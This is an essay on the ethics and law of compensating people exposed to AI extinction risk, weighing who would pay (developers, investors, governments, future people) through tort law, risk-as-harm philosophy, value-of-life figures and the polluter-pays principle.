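# Who owes compensation for imposing a risk of human extinction from AI

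## The argument for compensation and the question of who pays

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that building advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Many AI researchers take that probability seriously. If they are right, the people who build such systems are risking everyone's life, including the lives of billions who never agreed to it. Some philosophers and policy researchers conclude that everyone alive during the dangerous period deserves compensation, namely a share of what AI yields if things go well. The yield could be enormous because it includes cosmic resources, the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilisation with advanced AI could reach and use. Somebody has to provide this compensation, but its proponents have described who should receive it much more carefully than who should pay.

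### The girl in Azerbaijan

The usual source for the argument is two paragraphs in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020). Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume, without defending the assumption, that machine superintelligence, meaning general AI far beyond human cognitive capacities, will arrive this century, and they ask what policymakers should want in that case. They write that the transition carries some risk to humanity's existence, and that all humans bear this risk whether or not they take part in the project or consent to it. They call this a risk externality, since economists use "externality" for a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders. Their example is a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Because she shares the danger, they argue, norms of fairness require that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits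 if things turn out well.

The conclusion applies only to people who give fairness some weight. Bostrom and colleagues ask in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift people from the policies they already favour, without defending a moral theory. For anyone with a sense of fairness, the risk externality is a reason to favour wider sharing than before. The people with a claim include, at least, all humans alive when the dangerous transition happens. They are exposed persons, and anyone who raises someone else's chance of harm is a risk imposer.

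Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that, since everybody shares the risk, fairness requires at a minimum that everybody share in the upside. The paper, whose first version dates from 2016, generalises this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which urges policymakers who aim at the public good to consider arranging payment to people for the probable harm that others' activities expose them to. According to the paper, the principle matters most where full payment after the harm is impossible, because the victim would be dead or the perpetrator would lack the money or insurance. Under ordinary liability law, a driver who breaks someone's leg pays after the injury. Where waiting would leave the victim with nothing, the principle favours paying people in advance for the exposure itself, whether or not the harm occurs.

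In a footnote to the principle, Bostrom and colleagues note that many useful activities, such as experiments and new inventions, endanger some people and benefit others who never pay for the benefit. They warn that if a government charges the inventor for the danger but gives no credit for the benefit, the resulting incentives could be worse than if it had ignored both. AI firms could use this argument in their own defence, and the principle leaves them room to do so because policymakers need only "consider" an arrangement.

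### How large the risk is

Whether a benefit is "commensurate" presumably depends on the size of the risk. The latest large survey of AI researchers is the fourth in a series that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25%.

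These estimates cover both extinction and a future in which humans survive but are disempowered, so someone who answered 10% would put extinction alone at 10% or lower. The sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about a tenth, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

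The averages also hide wide disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared language models' answers with those of 1,321 researchers from the 2023 round, and found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts, which a panel made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, so these forecasts imply that extinction is no more likely than the catastrophe, and probably much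 less likely.

Some people who work or have worked at AI companies give higher estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, says about half. Both spoke in a series of video interviews described in a Czech press report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The nonprofit that made the series concedes that its interviewees are not a representative sample. The highest figure is from a news report cited in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), in which Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years if there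 is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These estimates are not measured frequencies, so it would be a mistake to use them to calculate exactly what anyone owes, but they do bear on whether the risk is trivial. A 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 10% risk to 800 million. Even if the median researcher's estimate is ten times too high, the expected death toll is still larger than that of most wars.

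### Payment only if nothing happens

Compensation for the risk of human extinction cannot be paid after the extinction occurs, because everyone who could pay or receive it would be dead. Unless it is paid beforehand, the only people who receive it will be those for whom the danger passed without harm.

Only survivors can collect compensation, so the payment must be larger than the expected loss. Let p be the extinction risk and L the sum that would make good the loss of one life, if any sum could. An exposed person loses L with probability p and collects a payment C with probability 1 − p. The two balance in expectation when (1 − p)C = pL, so C = pL / (1 − p). At a risk of 2%, C is about a fiftieth of L. At 10% it is a ninth, and at 50% it equals L. If we set L at $10 million for illustration, a 10% risk comes to about $1.1 million for each survivor, or close to $9 quadrillion for eight billion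 people, which is roughly eighty years of the world's present output. This figure leaves out the benefits AI would bring those people anyway, in medicine for instance, which a defender of the AI companies would want to subtract.

No company or state could pay such a sum out of present wealth, so the natural source is the gains from AI itself. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that self-copying probes could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, if no other civilisation has got there first, and that these stars could sustain something like 10^35 biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe. Even a very generous settlement with the present generation looks small compared with those resources.

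Even if a star system is a small share of the resources available, giving one to an exposed person as compensation takes it from someone else who would have used it. Over the timescales in question, nearly all of the people who lose out this way do not exist yet. They will not have built the AI or invested in the company that did, and no government will have acted in their name.

### A creditor without a debtor

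Bostrom and colleagues give a reason the girl is owed compensation but don't identify who owes it, and their wording helps explain how this gap escaped notice. They write that her risk comes "from the creation of machine superintelligence" and that "an AI development path" should provide for compensation, but a path cannot owe money. Their general principle mentions a perpetrator only as someone who may turn out to be insolvent, and it calls for policymakers to arrange payment without specifying who should pay.

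Readers tend to assume an answer to the question of who pays without noticing. One reader's online summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, explains under the heading "Universal benefit" that if you force someone to take a risk, it is only fair to compensate them out of the reward. In that sentence, the same "you" imposes the risk, collects the reward and pays the compensation. But if the compensation comes out of cosmic resources, the payer may be someone other than the party who imposed the risk.

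The objection to compensating exposed people out of cosmic resources is that a debt for imposing a risk falls on whoever imposed it, and the future people who would pay did not impose this one. Suppose a speeding driver narrowly misses a pedestrian, who is shaken but unhurt. Suppose also that the pedestrian is owed something for the danger, although it is disputed whether a harmless risk creates any debt. If the town council works out a fair amount and bills a child born eleven years later, it has billed the wrong person, even if the pedestrian's claim is valid and the amount is accurate.

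Who pays depends on who would otherwise have owned the resources. If the child is the driver's heir, it isn't strange for his debts to come out of the estate before she inherits. So if the AI companies would have ended up owning the galaxies, a payment out of those galaxies is a payment by the companies, and later generations lose only what the companies might have chosen to leave them. The objection applies only if the resources would have been open to everyone, or if future people had a claim to them in their own right. Most proposals for sharing out space also address this kind of case.

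### Debts and fair shares

Aristotle distinguished two kinds of justice, and much depends on which one the girl is appealing to. Corrective justice requires the person who did a wrong to put it right for the person who suffered it. The fact that the driver nearly killed the pedestrian both entitles her to payment and obliges him to provide it. Without him, her claim does not pass to a bystander who has the money. Distributive justice concerns fair shares of goods, regardless of who caused what. When a state taxes healthy people to care for someone with a congenital illness, it is not accusing them of causing the illness, so a taxpayer's protest that he did not cause it is irrelevant.

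The objection is therefore strong against compensation as a debt but much weaker against sharing the benefits fairly. Bostrom and colleagues ask for "compensation or benefit-sharing", which belong to different kinds of justice. They also give reasons for sharing that don't depend on a debt. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where, and most people value their first increments of wealth far more than later ones, so nearly everyone would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that spreads the gains. The gains may also be so large that sharing them costs little. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5% of output would give every human $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare. A person born in 2300 could hardly call sharing on that scale unjust on the ground that she never endangered anyone.

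She could say that a fair division has to include her too, but this creates a difficulty for the argument from exposure. If each of the 10^35 possible lives had an equal claim on 10^20 stars, everyone alive today would together be entitled to less than a hundred-thousandth of one star. Few people would divide things so mechanically, and there are respectable reasons for giving actual people priority over possible ones. But someone who wants a larger share for the present generation because it ran the risk is no longer appealing to a fair division that applies regardless of who caused the risk. She is claiming a debt again, so she has to identify who owes it.

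Two principles give competing answers to who should pay. The polluter-pays principle holds that whoever causes a harm or risk to others must bear its cost. The beneficiary-pays principle holds that whoever gains from the activity that creates the harm or risk must bear the cost, even if they did not cause it.

Under the polluter-pays principle, the driver owes the money and the child owes nothing. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, the child can owe something if, say, the driver was hurrying to sign the deal that made the town rich and she grew up on the proceeds. Future people across the galaxies would benefit from AI on an unprecedented scale, so a defender of cosmic compensation will probably want to rely on this principle. Awkwardly, it also implies that the girl in Azerbaijan, if she lives to see the good outcome, owes part of her own compensation, because she benefits too. The investors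 with the largest stakes would owe far more than she does, for the same reason.

### The candidates

AI developers, along with the investors who finance them in the hope of profit, are the most directly involved in imposing the risk. Many of the developers' employees know what the risk is said to be. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the Los Angeles Times reported. Irving says that the companies exaggerate how much their rivals constrain them and could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania.

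Governments are candidates because they allow the work to continue and have some power to restrain it. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to a Forecasting Research Institute report. The public is less directly connected to the risk, through the AI products people buy and the governments they elect. It is also possible that nobody owes anything, because if the danger never caused harm, there is nothing to repair. The last candidate is a fund made up of the resources of space, held in common, and drawing on it raises again the question of whether the child is the one paying.

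## The view that a risk which does no harm creates no debt

If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, the companies that built it can tell anyone who asks for compensation that they hurt nobody. Most people accept this reasoning in everyday life. They don't expect a driver who drifts over the centre line while reading a message, but meets no oncoming car, to compensate the people he might have killed. Corrective justice repairs losses, and a person who was exposed to a risk but survived it unharmed seems not to have suffered one.

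Negligence law, the usual basis for suing over carelessness in English-speaking countries, largely follows this view. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, explain that a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that she suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. Without harm the claim fails, however careless the conduct. One US appeals court called speeding "wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured". In 2008 the Supreme Court of Oregon rejected a suit by a smoker who said cigarettes had raised her risk of lung cancer, because a threat of future illness was not yet a loss. French and German law are structured differently but also treat harm as a key element.

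### The pipe fitter without an illness

The best-known American example is the Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter R.R. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley was a pipefitter for a commuter railway. From 1985 to 1988 he worked around asbestos for about an hour a day, stripping insulation and often covering himself in the dust. After an asbestos awareness class in 1987, he began to fear cancer. One of his expert witnesses put his added risk of death at 1% to 5% and the other at 1% to 3%, after allowing for his years of smoking. The more cautious forecasters put the risk from AI at about the same level.

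The railway admitted negligence. Buckley had no symptoms, so he sued for his emotional distress and the cost of future check-ups. The trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it because it found that his contact with the dust had been "massive, lengthy, and tangible". The Supreme Court sided with the railway, holding that he could not recover for distress "unless, and until, he manifests symptoms of a disease" and had no right to a lump sum for check-ups. Some people who escape unhurt can still win compensation, such as a worker whom negligence puts in immediate danger of physical injury, but the Court would not extend this to a disease that might appear decades later. The girl in Azerbaijan has an even weaker case than Buckley, because she has never heard of AI and so has no distress to claim for.

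Strictly, the ruling does not settle whether anyone owes money for a bare risk, because Buckley did not ask for that. Adar and Perry think such a claim would have been hopeless. But the U.S. Supreme Court refused the check-ups partly because "tens of millions of individuals" may have had comparable exposures. That gives courts a reason to fear a flood of lawsuits, but it doesn't show that the claimants are owed nothing. The words "unless, and until" matter more, because they let Buckley sue if he falls ill. The railway or its insurer will probably still be there to pay, so the ruling mostly makes him wait, whereas nobody can sue after an extinction.

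### Whether a risk is itself a harm

A defender of the AI companies could make a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the convenience of courts. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not Ronen Perry, who wrote *Negligence Without Harm*) gave such an argument in 1995, and Handfield and Pisciotta reconstruct it in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* Perry distinguishes epistemic probability from objective probability. Epistemic probability is, roughly, how strongly a rational person should believe something on the evidence. Objective probability is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, such as how often acts of a certain type cause injury. Suppose the evidence gave a one-in-four chance that an act would hurt you, but the objective chance was zero. Perry thinks we would then say that there had seemed to be a risk but there was none. So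 if any kind of risk is a harm, it has to be objective risk.

Objective risk is hard to define, though. A man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at someone and pulls the trigger, and the gun doesn't fire. One in six such trigger-pulls kills. But if earlier events determine everything that follows, then none kills among those exactly like this one, with the same spin and the same resting position. Nothing settles which group of acts is the right one to count. In practice people use the narrowest group for which they have figures, and that group changes as knowledge improves. Harm doesn't depend on knowledge in this way, since a broken leg does not become less broken when someone learns more about it. Perry therefore concludes that risk isn't plausibly a form of harm.

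In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe reaches the same conclusion about "pure" risks, which never turn into the harm they threaten and which the victim doesn't know about. If humanity survives, the girl's exposure is a pure risk. Rowe uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a legitimate interest, and argues that a pure risk sets back no interest on either interpretation of probability.

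On the subjective reading, a risk is somebody's degree of belief. Rowe imagines an attacker who means to load a bullet, loads a blank by mistake and fires at a man on a park bench. She believes she has a one-in-six chance of killing him, but he is in no danger, and her belief cannot by itself set back his interests. For the objective reading, Rowe imagines a machine that tumbles twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at the man if number 13 comes out. There is no risk before the machine starts, and the outcome is settled once a ball has dropped, so any harm from the risk itself would have to occur while the balls are tumbling. But if a perfect predictor, who knows every prior cause, foresaw that 13 would stay in, a guardian of the man's interests who learned this would pay nothing to stop the machine, even though removing the risk would be worth something if the risk were itself a harm.

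This is a problem for anyone who hopes to be compensated for having survived the risk from AI. If humanity survives and the outcome was determined all along, a perfect predictor in 2026 would have known that nobody would die. The median researcher's 10% estimate would then have reflected ignorance of the outcome, and the people exposed to the risk would have been as safe as the man facing the blank.

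Several philosophers have tried to explain what a person loses by being exposed to a risk that does no harm. According to Rowe, Claire Finkelstein argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one immediately lowers the victim's welfare. She points out that, other things being equal, everyone would prefer not to face a chance of harm, and that thwarting a preference makes a person worse off. A sceptic can answer that people really want to avoid the harm itself, and that the survivor avoided it.

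John Oberdiek argues that a person put at risk loses safe options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away a safe route, even from a walker who goes another way. Rowe objects that a trap changes the path itself, whereas a subjective risk changes only what someone believes. If the danger from AI is real, however, Oberdiek's account fits it unusually well, because a walker can choose another path but a threat to everyone on Earth makes every option a little less safe.

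Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers Rowe by redefining objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant facts that anyone could know. Because the facts fix this probability, it can affect the safety of someone who doesn't know it, just as heat can make a run unsafe for someone who hasn't seen a thermometer. If a perfect predictor could foresee that ball 13 would stay in, the objective risk was zero, so Rowe's example can't show that such a risk is harmless. If perfect prediction is impossible, the man may face a real risk from the moment the machine starts. Applied to AI, the argument implies only that the survivors were harmed if even the best-informed possible observer would have been unsure whether they would live. No survey of researchers can establish that such an observer would have been unsure.

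### Wrongs that hurt nobody

The debt may not require harm. Rowe accepts that a drunk driver who narrowly misses an unsuspecting pedestrian plausibly wrongs him, even though she does not harm him. Jotwell (2013), an online journal of legal reviews, discusses an article in which Oberdiek treats risking as a moral question in its own right. On that approach, wrongly exposing someone to a risk is still wrong when no injury follows. Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) goes further and argues that intentionally imposing a risk on people who have not consented can both wrong and harm them. As Rowe describes this argument, the wrong lies in aiming at a harm the victim hasn't agreed to. Most AI developers fit that description badly, since they are not aiming at extinction.

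Adar and Perry would abolish the harm requirement and let people sue over any foreseeable and unreasonable risk. They argue that current doctrine is incoherent, because people have a duty of care to others, but breaching it has no legal consequence until someone is hurt. They also argue that it is unfair to leave a wronged person with no remedy, able only to hope that the danger passes. If the law's purpose is to make people careful, they add, waiting for an accident is an indirect way to do it. The remedies they consider include injunctions, token damages, punitive damages, surrender of profits, and damages measured by the size of the risk. So even if their reform succeeded, the girl might not get what Bostrom and colleagues think she deserves, because a court could recognise the wrong done to her and award her only one dollar.

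It is also hard to say where such a right would stop. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, writes that attempts to spell out a right against risk run into "notorious puzzles". If everyone has a right that others impose no risk on them, ordinary driving constantly infringes it. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest a baseline under which, if nobody behaves carelessly, nobody counts as having imposed a risk, though they concede that this is "something of a legal fiction". It would also let an AI developer argue that it imposed no risk because it took every reasonable precaution, although many people would call it careless to build a system at all if it had a one in ten chance of causing extinction.

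### A promise to pay the dead

The philosopher David McCarthy has the most developed theory of debts for risk. He holds that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, and that whoever infringes a right owes compensation, other things being equal. Neither claim requires an injury, so the theory seems to imply that near misses create debts everywhere. McCarthy avoids this by allowing more than one form of compensation. Being exposed to a risk worsens a person's prospects, and compensation must restore them. Under what he calls the Direct Payment rule, the risk imposer pays the expected loss, which is $10 for a one-in-ten chance of losing $100. Under the Natural Lottery rule, he pays nothing at first but must compensate the victim in full if the harm occurs. That guarantee also restores her prospects, so if the harm never occurs, she has already been compensated and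 he owes her nothing more.

This gives the AI companies a better defence than the claim that risk isn't harm. They could accept that they infringed everyone's rights and still say that survivors have no further claim, just as an insured driver owes nothing to the people he narrowly missed. But the defence depends on a promise of compensation that somebody could keep. McCarthy describes a hospital visitor whose chance of an incurable cancer rises slightly when researchers accidentally irradiate her. No later payment could make up for her early death. But a fairly modest sum might have persuaded her to accept the risk beforehand, so paying her that sum immediately suits her case better. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or to collect, so the Natural Lottery rule gives an exposed person nothing, and the only remaining option is to pay people for the exposure itself.

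Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy against Stephen Perry while conceding Perry's main point, that a risk need not be a harm. They say it is enough that imposing a risk can be a wrong. They judge blame by the probability a reasonable person would have assigned on the evidence available at the time. The man with the revolver therefore wronged his target even if the position of the cylinder guaranteed a miss, because he could not have known that. If they are right, AI developers could not defend themselves by pointing out afterwards that everyone lived. Handfield and Pisciotta admit that a theory based on harm probably describes existing law better, but they offer McCarthy's as a standard for judging and reforming that law.

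A claim could still fail because of its timing. Vincent's *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk* discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Glen Robinson to let people exposed to toxic substances sue for the value of the risk. Robinson would allow such suits only while the threat continues, and would refuse damages once everyone knows that the harm will not come. A plan that pays people only if humanity survives would therefore pay them when, under his rule, their claim had lapsed.

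Vincent doubts that Robinson's proposal fits existing law. Suppose you are in a room with four doors, with hungry lions behind three and safety behind the fourth. If I lock the safe door, I have taken something from you, and Vincent compares this to cases in which courts compensate patients whose doctors destroyed their only chance of recovery. If I instead unlock a lion's door that had been locked, your odds get worse but your death is not yet certain, so Vincent sees no loss yet. That seems to describe correctly what courts compensate. But most people in that room would want a good deal of money before they let anyone unlock another lion's door, and direct payment is meant to estimate that price.

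A different objection is that paying people for exposure to a risk gives the real victims too little. Contractualism is the moral theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. "Ex ante" contractualists judge those principles by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, so they discount a possible death by its probability. Suppose a factory exposes 100 people to a 1% risk of death and pays each of them $100,000. If one of them dies, her family has $100,000 for a loss that economists would value at perhaps $10 million, while the 99 survivors hold the other $9.9 million. Critics say her death gives her a claim to the full $10 million.

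Pooling can solve this problem for ordinary risks. Handfield and Pisciotta describe a hybrid rule under which each risk imposer pays the expected harm into a fund, which compensates only those who are injured. Extinction risk cannot be pooled, because either everybody dies or nobody does. No victim would be left to claim the missing 99%, and no survivors would have it. Each victim would still have a complaint, even though she could not make it. The discounted sum, paid beforehand, is the most that anyone could receive for a death in the catastrophe.

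### The size of the debt

Economists price small risks with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) notes that US government agencies use values of about $10 million or more. At that value, a person exposed to a 1% extinction risk is owed $100,000. For 8.2 billion people, the total is $820 trillion, about seven years of world output at roughly $115 trillion a year.

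| Extinction risk | Owed to each person | Owed to 8.2 billion people | Years of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $82 trillion | 0.7 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $820 trillion | 7 |
| 2% | $200,000 | $1,640 trillion | 14 |
| 10% | $1 million | $8,200 trillion | 71 |

These sums are for compensation paid before the event, so they leave out the increase needed if only survivors collect. The table also assumes that the price of a risk is proportional to its size, which is reasonable for small risks but doubtful for large ones. Few people would accept certain death for $10 million, so the figure in the bottom row is probably too low.

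The $10 million is an American figure, equal to about 118 times US output per person. If each country valued its people's lives at the same multiple of its own output per person, the total debt at a 1% risk would fall to about $135 trillion, a little over one year of world output. An American would still be owed $100,000. The girl in Azerbaijan, where output per person is around $7,000, would be owed about $8,000.

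Many people find that unequal treatment offensive, since the girl has as much life to lose as an American. Economists who use lower figures for poor countries reply that they are measuring what people would give up for safety. A government that made poor families buy protection at American prices would leave them with less to spend on food. This is a good reply when a country is deciding how to use its own money, but it is much weaker when a foreign company does the endangering, because lower figures make poor people cheaper to endanger. Her defenders face a difficulty, though, because McCarthy's test also supports a smaller sum. Under that test, she is owed what would restore her prospects, or what she would have accepted beforehand, and $8,000 would change her life more than an American's. Still, poverty can make people accept bad bargains, so a low price doesn't show that the bargain was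 fair. A single worldwide figure avoids the problem, and setting it nearer the world average would keep the total down.

### A check on the method

Jones uses the same multiplication to ask how much society should spend on reducing AI risk. The result is $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head, even though he counts only people already alive. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 a person, or about 35% of a year's output, far more than was actually spent. Jones does not claim, however, that 4% was the right amount.

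In the March 2025 draft he models people trading consumption for safety. The baseline case has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Halving either the risk or the value of life lowers this to 8.3%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1%, and in 33.1% of them the best choice is to spend nothing.

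These percentages are hard to reconcile with the model's assumptions. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but the spending costs $85,000 a person. The formula appears to compare ten years of protection with one year of cost. If so, the baseline case would justify no spending unless there are cheaper ways to reduce the risk. The percentages depend partly on how effectively spending reduces the risk, but the $100,000 measures only how bad the exposure is, so it does not depend on this part of the model.

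Jones's earlier work points to a better argument that nobody owes anything. He found that if AI also lowers mortality, people might rationally accept fairly large risks to get it. McCarthy's test compares an exposed person's prospects with what they would have been otherwise, so a sufficiently good chance of a longer life could offset the danger and leave no debt. That may be true of someone with money and a modern hospital nearby, but it would be true of the girl in the village only if the new medicine was likely to reach her.

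## The view that AI developers and their investors owe it

Anyone who thinks people exposed to the risk are owed compensation will probably look first to the companies that build advanced AI and the investors who finance them, because they chose the work and expect to profit from it. Governments wrote the polluter-pays principle, which seems to fit this case, for a narrower purpose than its name suggests, and in its original form it would not entitle the girl in Azerbaijan to any compensation.

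### A rule for prices and a rule for wrongs

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, brought the principle into international policy with its *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972). Under these, a polluter bears the cost of the measures public authorities choose to keep the environment in "an acceptable state". The product's price should reflect that cost, and governments should not cover it with subsidies that distort trade. Otherwise, a steelmaker whose government buys its smoke filters could undersell a foreign rival that buys its own.

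The 1972 definition does not oblige the polluter to pay anyone, including victims, as the OECD explained in *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002). In the strict sense, the principle covers only the cost of preventing and controlling pollution. Some people infer that a factory that meets its emission standard owes nothing for the smoke it still puts out. Since the 1980s many governments have moved towards a broad sense, which adds green taxes, clean-up costs and compensation. A Belgian law of 1999, for example, makes polluters of the sea pay to repair the damage they do. But in 2002 the OECD knew of no binding international instrument that clearly laid down the broad sense. Under Principle 16 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, national authorities should only consider the idea that polluters should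 pay "in principle", while respecting the public interest and avoiding distortions of trade.

Dangerous AI would be more like a chemical plant that might explode than a power station that smokes every day. The OECD's *Application of the Polluter-Pays Principle to Accidental Pollution* (1989) covers such plants. The operator pays for reasonable safety measures that the authorities introduce before any accident, so the duty to pay begins with the risk, as it does in the proposal by Bostrom and colleagues. But the money goes on inspections, emergency plans and safer equipment, and the OECD expressly excluded measures to compensate victims for their economic losses. If governments applied this to AI, the companies would pay for official testers and their own safety research, which would reduce the danger to the girl but give her no money.

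The polluter-pays slogan covers two rules. The first is a pricing rule, which makes an activity carry its full cost so that people do less of it when it isn't worth the damage. It hardly matters who receives the money, so it can go to the treasury. The second is a rule of repair, which belongs to corrective justice. The polluter owes the people he endangered, and paying the treasury does not settle that debt. At American values of a statistical life, exposing everyone alive to a 1% risk of extinction comes to about $820 trillion. The pricing rule implies that a company that cannot cover that sum should not build the system, and the rule of repair implies that if the company builds it anyway, it owes the money to the people it endangered.

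The two rules can also identify different payers. The OECD defines the polluter as the party that controls the polluting activity, which for AI is the developer. In 1975 the European Commission used a wider definition that includes anyone who "creates conditions leading to such damage". That would include investors, chipmakers and data centre owners. The Commission wanted to place the charge where it would be easiest to administer and do the most for the environment. Those criteria are sensible for collecting a tax, but they don't establish who wronged the girl.

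### The plea of ignorance

Philosophers have mostly argued about the rule of repair in connection with climate change. In 1999 Henry Shue argued that when one party gains an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent, the others may demand that it later carry extra burdens at least as large as that advantage. In 2004 Stephen Gardiner drew a comparison with everyday life, where someone who accidentally breaks another person's property usually has some duty to fix it, even if they didn't know that what they were doing was dangerous.

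Simon Caney set out the main objections to making polluters pay in 2005. Many of the people who emitted greenhouse gases are dead, and it is hard to see why their descendants should pay. Some polluters are poor. Others burned coal long before anyone could have known that it warmed the planet, and charging them for that seems unfair. Shue's answer to the last objection is that making people bear the cost of what they did isn't a punishment, so it doesn't require them to have been at fault. Caney later suggested a compromise in which people who were excusably ignorant pay no more than they gained from their emissions.

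These objections do little to help AI developers. Most of them are alive, and their companies are among the best funded in history. Their leaders have talked about the danger for years. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he co-founded OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, though that phrase covers more than extinction. Hubinger and Nanda were still working for two of these companies when they gave their estimates.

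In the climate debate, people disagree about when ignorance stopped being an excuse. Many choose 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report. OpenAI never had that excuse, because Altman warned about the risk from AI before the company was founded.

Some other people have a stronger plea of ignorance. The researchers who worked out how to train neural networks in the 1980s could hardly have foreseen today's systems, and they probably owe nothing for them. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has repeatedly called fears of extinction overblown. If he is wrong, he has misjudged an argument he knows well, which is a weaker excuse than never having heard it. An engineer who joined an AI laboratory last year is in much the same position as LeCun.

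AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) offers an explanation of why people who believe AI could cause extinction still build it, without assuming they are wicked or insincere. Someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet, which she thinks has a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage her career. If it would end her career, she would have to value humanity's future at a hundred times that career before stopping made sense for her, and many decent people don't. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on others. This is the usual argument for a pricing rule, since a charge would make her count the harm to others that she now leaves out. The example also weakens the plea of ignorance, because she knows the odds and goes ahead.

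### The pilot and the people below

Tort law, the law of injuries, offers another test. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that a victim has a right to compensation for an injury caused by a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in kind from the risks she imposes in return. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below him, who pose no comparable risk to him. If he crashes into a roof, he is liable even if he flew carefully. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other for a collision unless one of them flew badly. The test is based on the idea that everyone has a right to roughly the same security.

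AI developers are like the pilot because they impose a much greater risk on others than others impose on them. The girl's family may impose small risks, such as by keeping a bad-tempered dog, but nothing they do exposes OpenAI's staff to a danger on the scale of extinction. Developers impose comparable risks only on one another, as the two pilots do, so an engineer at one leading laboratory has a weak claim for compensation from another.

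Fletcher separates whether the victim has a right from whether this defendant must pay. He recognises two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In one case of ignorance, a man sounded his horn in thick fog to warn a tugboat that was heading for the shore. The captain took the sound for a signal he had arranged with someone else and steered towards it. The man could not have known about the signal, so he was not liable when the tug ran aground. Fletcher thinks a victim keeps her right even when the defendant is excused, and that she might deserve priority in a social insurance scheme. If AI developers had a good excuse, the girl could still have a claim, but someone else would have to meet it.

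Fletcher wanted payment only when the risk ends in injury. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, replied that Fletcher's own reasoning implies people should "be taxed for risks, not sued for harms". If the wrong lies in enjoying an activity that makes other people less secure, it happens while the danger lasts, and an accident usually ends the enjoyment. Hurd's conclusion is close to what Bostrom and colleagues propose.

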